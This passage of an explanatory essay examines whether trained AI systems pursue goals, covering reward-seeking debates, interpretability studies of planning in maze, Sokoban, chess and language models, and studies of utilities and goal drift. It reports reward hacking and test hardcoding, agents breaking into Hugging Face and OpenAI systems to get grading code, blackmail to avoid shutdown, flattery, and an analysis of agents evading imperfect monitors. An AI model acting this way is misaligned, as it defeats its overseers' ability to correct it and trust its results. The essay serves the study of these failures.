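Here R is the reward, usually measured against an average, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action. If R is positive, the action becomes more probable, along with the processes in the network that led to it. If R is negative, the action becomes less probable. The reward sets the size and direction of a change to the weights, and the network doesn't have to observe it. For example, the warehouse robot's input is a plan of the maze and doesn't include the −1 for each move. On Turner's view, reward shapes a system's habits of thought, and we have to find out separately what those habits aim at.

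Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimiser rewarded for eating pizza would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly aimed for reward in this sense.

Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question that another reader posted online. The clearest cases are programs such as AlphaZero, which look ahead and choose the move with the best predicted result. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead in a model. Developers train most language models with methods of roughly this kind, so the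 essay still covers the case that people argue about most.

Language models also cheat. For example, a model asked to write a function may instead write the expected answers to the tests into its code. In a follow-up, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argues that this doesn't show that the model cares about the score itself, though many people took it as proof that he was wrong. He calls the cheating *specification gaming*, an unintended way of doing what earns a high score. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gradually led a model towards chances to rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

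Turner has withdrawn one of the original arguments, however. In 2022, he thought training was unlikely to reinforce thoughts about reward in a system that had never encountered the concept, much as people come to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it unprompted.

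He has also said he would be proved wrong if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations, without being told or taught to, and also tried to influence the reward itself.

The best evidence against Turner so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents also got into OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. These actions are much closer to tampering with a score than writing test answers into a program is.

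The incident still doesn't meet Turner's criterion, because nobody offered the agents a choice between the score and the task. An agent that wanted only to complete its task might also want to know what counted as completing it. Asking the agents what they want wouldn't settle the matter. As Turner points out, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward for its own sake, want it for some other purpose, use the word loosely to mean doing well, or imitate how AI systems talk in its training text. But the incident makes it hard to believe that scoring plays no part in what such agents pursue.

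### A simulator of many characters

Hubinger's and Turner's arguments were both originally about networks that start from nothing and learn by trial and error. Language models are first trained to predict text. In 2022, a writer using the name Janus proposed thinking of a pretrained model as a *simulator*. To continue a letter from a furious customer, the model has to write what a furious customer would write, and to continue a detective story, what the detective would do next. The customer wants a refund and the detective wants to find the murderer, but the model stops imitating either goal as soon as the text changes. On this view, pretraining produces a system that can imitate nearly any goal and has none of its own. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely to appear.

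Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's attempts to find out why its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where a model working as an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or safety training might have left a gap. At the time, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations rather than tasks where agents used tools.

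They favour the last explanation. When the model met a dilemma unlike its safety training, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do. In one test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of made-up stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them specifically about blackmail, and this alone reduced the misbehaviour significantly. Reinforcement learning reduced it further, which we wouldn't expect if reinforcement learning had caused it.

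A system whose goals depend on what name it has been given is a poor fit for the idea of a fixed goal. But the tests don't show that every goal in a language model is a borrowed one. The assistant kept its name in the original scenario and still misbehaved fairly often. Long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may also build habits that no character in the training text had. (Whether the model or the character should count as having the goal is a separate problem.)

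### Bengio's account of implicit goals

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, draws on imitation and reward together to explain the year's incidents. People wrote the training text while pursuing goals of their own, so the patterns that a model learns to reproduce carry those goals with them. Reinforcement learning then adds others, in three kinds of training:

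- *Reasoning*: the model learns to write a private chain of thought that helps it to answer questions with checkable answers.
- *Agentic training*: it learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people.
- *Alignment training*: it learns to behave in ways that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict they would approve of.

Training can produce goal-directed behavior without anyone writing down a goal. Alignment training, for instance, rewards whatever raters like, and they often like flattery. Bengio thinks this is why models tell people what they want to hear. He attributes self-preservation in models to two things: staying in operation is useful for almost any task, and the human writing they imitate is full of people trying to survive.

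Bengio says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight. In his account, reinforcement learning leaves a system acting *as if* it wanted the things that used to earn reward, even after the rewards have stopped. He says the argument does not depend on the system having experiences. His claim about behaviour could be false, and it was false in CoinRun, where training rewarded the coin but outside the training levels the agent behaved as if it were pursuing the right-hand end of the level. Bengio suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, but this is sensible only if we have some independent idea of the goal. Turner similarly criticises him for treating it as true by definition that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward.

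A more precise version of the argument appeared in December, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026), by Bengio, Metger and Baum. It considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the mission is worth 10 and the penalty is 20. An agent that obeys the rules completes half its missions and earns 5 on average. One that breaks them completes 90%, so it earns 9 minus 20 times its chance of getting caught:

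| Violations the monitor catches | Average reward for breaking the rules | Average reward for obeying them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 − 6 = 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 − 2 = 7 | 5 |

With the better monitor, training favours obedience. But if the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor during training, the figures can move from the first row to the second, and more training then makes the agent less safe. An agent like this treats a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want.

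Extra alignment training may not help, because an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary work can obey the rules in one and break them in the other. Bengio, Metger and Baum offer this to explain how the agents in the Hugging Face incident could understand their safety instructions and still act against them. But the argument only shows which policy gets the most reward, and gradient descent doesn't always find that policy. A model that came to dislike cheating before ever trying it might rarely cheat, and so rarely be rewarded for it.

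### Choosing a goal on purpose

Developers would like to use training to choose a system's goals. Kutasov and colleagues began in the obvious way, with thousands of dilemmas much like the ones in their tests, in which the assistant always refused to do the wrong thing. They report these results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
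|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

Showing the model what to do had surprisingly little effect, even in situations almost identical to the test, while showing it why worked much better. The last row is the most interesting because in that data the *user* has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model has to act. The quality of the advice also mattered. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

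Training on similar dilemmas also improved the test results but did little to improve the model's behaviour in general. In separate audits, the model trained on advice behaved best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This looks similar to the CoinRun result. The training data fit both "behave well" and "don't do this sort of thing in this sort of test", and training favoured the narrower lesson.

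In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the benefits would last through training that rewards cheating, which is the kind Bengio worries about.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Li, Wichers and colleagues, is a closer language-model counterpart to CoinRun. After pretraining, the researchers trained models on documents that discussed a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave, and then put them through alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. In CoinRun, both "right" and "coin" fitted the training data, and the agent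 learned "right" because it was easier to learn. With the spec documents, the researchers could influence which values a model learned from the same examples of good behaviour.

Others at Anthropic are less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

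These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already defined and could measure, so their agents could try one method after another until the scores improved. A model's whole character is much harder to measure. Kutasov and colleagues found one method that carried over and one that mostly didn't, and they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Developers seem able to push a model towards particular goals, sometimes with very little data, but they can't yet predict how broadly the effects will extend.

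Testing more behaviour will help only up to a point, because a model may behave well in every situation anyone thinks to test. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their writing reveals less than it used to. His team is therefore studying the activity inside the network to try to work out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

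## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

To study what a model is "thinking", researchers look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. Even a small network has tens of thousands of them, and none comes with a label. When people report that they have found a goal among these numbers, they may mean any of three things:

- *A target*: the activations record what or where the target is, and the network uses this record to choose what to do.
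- *A plan*: the network works out a series of steps towards the target before it takes the first one.
- *A lasting goal*: a single outcome governs everything the network does, whatever the situation.

A network can mark a target and move towards it without planning. It can also plan very well without keeping the same goal, as the warehouse planner does when someone changes its destination.

### Reading activations and changing them

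Suppose the warehouse robot runs on a trained network, and we want to know whether the network keeps track of the parcel. We run it in a thousand mazes, recording the activations and where the parcel was. We then train a probe to predict the parcel's position from the activations alone. The simplest kind is a *linear* probe, which gives each possible position k a score:

score_k = w_k · h

Here h is the list of activations and w_k is the list of weights the probe has learned for position k. The probe picks the position with the highest score. If it is usually right in mazes that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about where the parcel is.

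But the network may not use that information. A network that receives a picture of the maze will encode many things in the picture, perhaps including the colour of the floor. A powerful probe may also do some of the computation itself, for instance by working out a route from walls that the network has merely copied. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

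The other method is to *intervene*, changing the activations while the network is running and watching what it does. In *activation patching*, researchers copy in activations from a different run, such as one where the parcel was in the bottom right-hand corner. In *steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. If the robot then drives to the bottom right-hand corner even though the parcel is at the top, the changed activations must have been guiding it. If it still drives to the parcel, the probe had found something the network wasn't using, at least not there.

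Interventions are stronger evidence than probes because they test how the information affects the network's output, whereas a probe only finds a correlation. They can still mislead. A crude edit may break the network, so researchers compare it with random edits of the same size. An edit may also fail because the network keeps a copy of the information elsewhere.

### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During one network's training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

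Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. The researchers could predict its choice 82% of the time from just three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps.

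About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in another maze. If the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. When they set one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

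The researchers could only partly control the network this way. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the network followed the path to a chosen square with an average probability per move of about 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they hadn't found. They also had difficulty sending the network to places far from its usual path to the top right-hand corner.

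These results are good evidence that the network uses a target. They don't show whether it works out a route or just heads for the marked spot one move at a time. They are also evidence against a lasting goal, because the same network went for the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game, although its design allowed three rounds of computation before each move.

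The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". These probes did much better than ones that saw only the board, so the network must have worked out a good deal of this information itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

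The paths also developed in a way that looks like planning. Several grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a short route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, the extra computation made the predicted paths more accurate.

To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels these were routes for the player, and in others they were routes for pushing a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

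| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, using the probe's weights | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's path, using random weights | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's path, using the probe's weights | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's path, using random weights | 32% | 31% | 4% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this kind does it. Certain channels store future moves, and the weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets a different path form.

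So trial and error can produce a procedure that plans, much like the learned optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. But the board has only 64 squares, and the network's activations correspond to it square by square, which makes plans unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their network has only ever had to put boxes on targets, so we can't tell whether it has a lasting goal or just a skill it uses whenever it sees boxes.

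### A checkmate found and then dropped

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one couldn't, because these were more likely to require looking ahead.

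In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its decision to move the knight. The researchers made a small change to the board in each puzzle, recorded the network's activations, and copied those for one square at a time into a run on the original board. Copying the activations for the square White moves to on its second move lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one White moves to first, the most important other square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

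The researchers also deleted one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the chance of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could predict the move White would make after Black's reply with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that would bring out this behaviour, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies a lot from one position to another.

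A network can also find a winning plan and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles where the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described still operated in these puzzles, and in 97% of cases the part of the network that predicts the winner rated the correct move above the one the network chose.

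The network's last layers seem to bias it towards quiet, safe moves over sacrifices, which is usually sensible. When the researchers steered the activations to counter this bias, the network chose the right move in 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. A planner inside a network may therefore be only one influence on what the network does. Someone who had found the planner and assumed that it alone determined the network's moves would have mispredicted the network's move in all these puzzles.

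### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it writes one word at a time. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted activations for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

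Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. They tried a simpler kind of steering on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme with "sing" into a rhyme with "light", they added the difference between the average activations for first lines with each rhyme. Before steering, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too. Maar and colleagues conclude that this sort of planning is universal in language models.

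Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if some of its activations cause it both to write a particular word later and to choose earlier words that fit. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must represent "accountant" before it chooses "an" over "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, did this consistently. Suppressing the activations for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line around it.

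The objection that probes may find unused information turned out to be right for some of these models. Ma and Rui (2026), in a second paper called *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. This worked in the largest models of all three families they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme:

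- In Gemma-3-27B, the model switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time.
- In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. These models were still taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though a probe could read it at the line break.

The main tests used only five pairs of couplets, so the 63% could be anywhere from 48% to 78%, but the gap between the models is much too large for the small sample to explain. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to just five *attention heads*, components that move information from one word to another.

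Their result also suggests a less exciting explanation for some of the steering results. Maar and colleagues edited either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better, and in most models that was the last word. That word determines the rhyme, so changing it is a bit like giving the model a different first line. The changed words in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning, but even a planned rhyme is a target for only one line, and the next couplet will have a different one.

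### A map inside a language model

A language model that takes actions can have a target in the world rather than in its own text. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes, then looked for a target and plans in its activations.

In those tests, the model made the best possible move about 97% of the time in 7 × 7 mazes, but only 79% of the time in 15 × 15 ones. Every move was optimal on open grids, compared with two thirds on the grids with the most walls. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

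A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing the goal but be mistaken about where things are. The researchers therefore recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason in writing. They trained probes to use these activations and a square's coordinates to identify the square as wall, open floor, goal or the model's own marker. In 11 × 11 mazes, a linear probe identified 39% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 76%.

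The maps that the better probe produced are blurred. They usually include the true goal square, but they mark several of its neighbours as goals too, and they miss many of the walls. The single best guess for the goal or the marker was less than two squares out on average, even in the largest mazes. (Since a linear probe did so badly, some of the work may have been done by the neural network that replaced it.)

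Next, the researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of its moves were right according to the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the map. For instance, if the map places the goal two squares too far to the right, the model may walk past the real goal toward the mapped one. This suggests that many of its failures came from errors in its map of the maze rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

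I would not put much weight on the 58%, however.

Some wrong moves would match the map by chance, since there are only four directions. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one overall (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single goal square. The fit improves when they allow up to ten candidate positions, but this also makes more moves count as right.

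Researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The probe predicted all ten at once, so later predictions couldn't depend on earlier ones. Before the model had reasoned, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get them right in 0.1% of cases, but that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. The activations seem to contain a rough but unreliable plan.

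Reasoning changed what the probes could read:

| What the probe tried to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is on each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |

After the model reasoned, its next few moves were easier to decode with probes, but sequences of five or more moves were harder. Arghal and colleagues think the model shifts from representing the whole maze to choosing its next action. But it may still represent the whole maze in a form that these probes can't decode.

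The interventions were less successful. In 7 × 7 mazes, the researchers moved the goal or the model's marker, recorded the activations, and copied them into a run on the original maze. The model's action didn't change in any of 456 attempts when they copied one layer at a time, but it always changed when they copied every layer at once. As a check, they copied activations between mazes that called for the same move, and the action stayed the same all 144 times.

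Replacing every layer at the words that describe the maze is much like showing the model another maze, so it reveals little about where the target is stored. The model may still use its map even though the single-layer edits failed, because the information may be spread over many layers. But their failure makes the evidence from the language model weaker than the evidence from the cheese network, where changing one number could change the destination. Arghal and colleagues call the causal link an open challenge.

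### No lasting goal so far

The experiments support different claims about different networks:

| Network | A target it uses | A plan | A lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Yes, edits redirect it | Not tested | No, it pursues the cheese or the corner depending on the maze |
| Sokoban network | Yes, for each box | Yes, edits change the route | Unclear, since it has only one task |
| Leela's network | Yes, the squares of future moves | Yes, in some positions, but other preferences can override it | Unclear, since it only plays chess |
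| Language models writing couplets | Yes, a rhyme | In some models, for one line | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B in a maze | Probes can read one, but its use is unproven | Probes can read a rough one | Not tested, and the goal square came from the prompt |

The Sokoban and chess networks show that a system can solve difficult problems by planning towards targets that change with every level or position. None of the experiments shows that the system also needs a single outcome that all those targets serve. To find such an outcome in a language model, researchers would have to identify activations that play the same role in very different tasks, such as solving mazes and answering email, and then show that editing them changes what the model does in all those tasks.

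A probe can also detect only what researchers have trained it to detect. Arghal and colleagues could train one to find the goal square because they had placed the goal themselves. If the model had been pursuing something nobody had thought of, their probes would not have detected it.

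## Do language-model agents pursue stable goals?

Researchers can study a model's behaviour without first knowing what a goal would look like inside a network. They give the model a task, change the circumstances and watch what it keeps doing. But the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose an AI fund manager buys shares in low-emission companies all year. It may have a lasting goal of cutting emissions, which it would also pursue in other jobs. It may have a temporary goal that comes from the prompt and ends when the prompt is removed. Or it may have a trained habit, such as repeating whatever it did last quarter, which would continue even if its purchases did nothing to cut emissions.

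### Doing less than it can

A model that falls short of a goal may lack the ability to reach it, or may have the ability and not use it. Formal measures such as MEG don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

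In the simplest task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to stack the two tallest. It can measure a block with a command that has a typical error of about 10%, and repeat the measurement to get a better estimate. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. It has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16 cm scores 1 if its towers do average 16 cm.

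The hard part is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues gave each model a separate task of stating only the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they took a real set of blocks, added errors from the model's record to the heights, and stacked the two blocks that looked tallest. The average height of these towers was their estimate of what the model could build. They did the same for harder tasks, such as dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height while the environment scrambled a fifth of the model's moves and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

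A spring 2025 study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are now old. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but may have fallen slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one and built a worse tower than it could have. The length of the text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the drop.

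Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when its prompt urged it to "really go for it" and worse ones when the prompt said its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not reach the height its measuring skill allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task, though all the tasks involved blocks.

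A temporary goal explains why the models built towers at all. Their lack of effort looks more like a trained habit. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained these models to keep their output short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. One could test this by having a single command return ten measurements. If a model that used to stop after one measurement then built the best tower, its habit of brevity would have been what held it back. If it ignored nine of the ten measurements, there would have to be another explanation.

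### Five hundred outcomes in order

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for the utilities that best fitted all the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and the chance of choosing x over y is:

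P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the utility gap between two outcomes into a probability. If both variances are 0.5 and the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such utilities fitted its answers. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences of the kind that ruined the fruit trader. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% one would expect from a model that answered by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". (Their models date from early 2025 or before.)

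Yet models' answers can also change a great deal when a question is repeated or its format changes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and its response differed in nearly every sample. Mazeika and colleagues expected some dependence on format, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model picks the parrot every time when it is option A, but only 40% of the time when it is option B. The average is 70%, which the fitted utilities represent as a mild preference for parrots. They don't show that swapping the options changed most of the answers. Similarly, a model that always answered "A" would average 50% and appear indifferent between the options.

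Both findings can be true. The utilities describe a model's average answers to one kind of question, and an average can be orderly even when the individual answers are not. Similarly, support for a tax may hardly change from month to month in polls that use the same wording, even if a new wording would move it by ten points. The low rate of circles is still evidence of order, because a model that just favoured the first option would produce many circles once the orders were averaged. But this evidence covers only one question in one format, and a different question might produce another ranking that was just as orderly.

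The format also requires a model to write "A" or "B" even if it has a preferential gap between the options, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete, though they grant that decisive answers could in principle be arranged at random. But because the models were told to choose, their decisiveness is weak evidence that they have no gaps.

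A model that ranks outcomes consistently doesn't necessarily have a goal. The ranking predicts which outcome the model will name, and it might come from a habit of answering as a well-read, considerate person would. Researchers could test this by taking two outcomes between which the model states a strong preference and building the same choice into unrelated tasks, such as planning a trip or fixing a program. The model would have to do its assigned task slightly worse to bring about the outcome it said it preferred. A lasting goal would be the best explanation if the model did this in task after task, but a habit of answering would be enough to explain a preference that appeared only when someone asked about it.

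### A fund manager under pressure

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation made these goals conflict. The model then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never told it to change its own. The drift score is how far this pressure lowers the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

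The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Telling the model in two extra sentences that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other removed most of the drift. Appeals to helpfulness, such as an email about the needs of pension funds, caused more drift than blunt demands.

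Changing goals on schedule was harder. In another version, the prompt told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some of which had 64 quarters of profit-seeking before it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were generally worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

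Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking quarters with one long message that repeated a single token, most models drifted very little, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. Since those strings contained no rival goal to adopt, the models seem to have been continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, even when it was nonsense. Arike and colleagues call this suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

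Later work supports these findings. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, since superseded, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a firmly worded prompt, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had them take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had been told to maximise profit but had drifted towards green stocks. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. In a longer version with a scheduled change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

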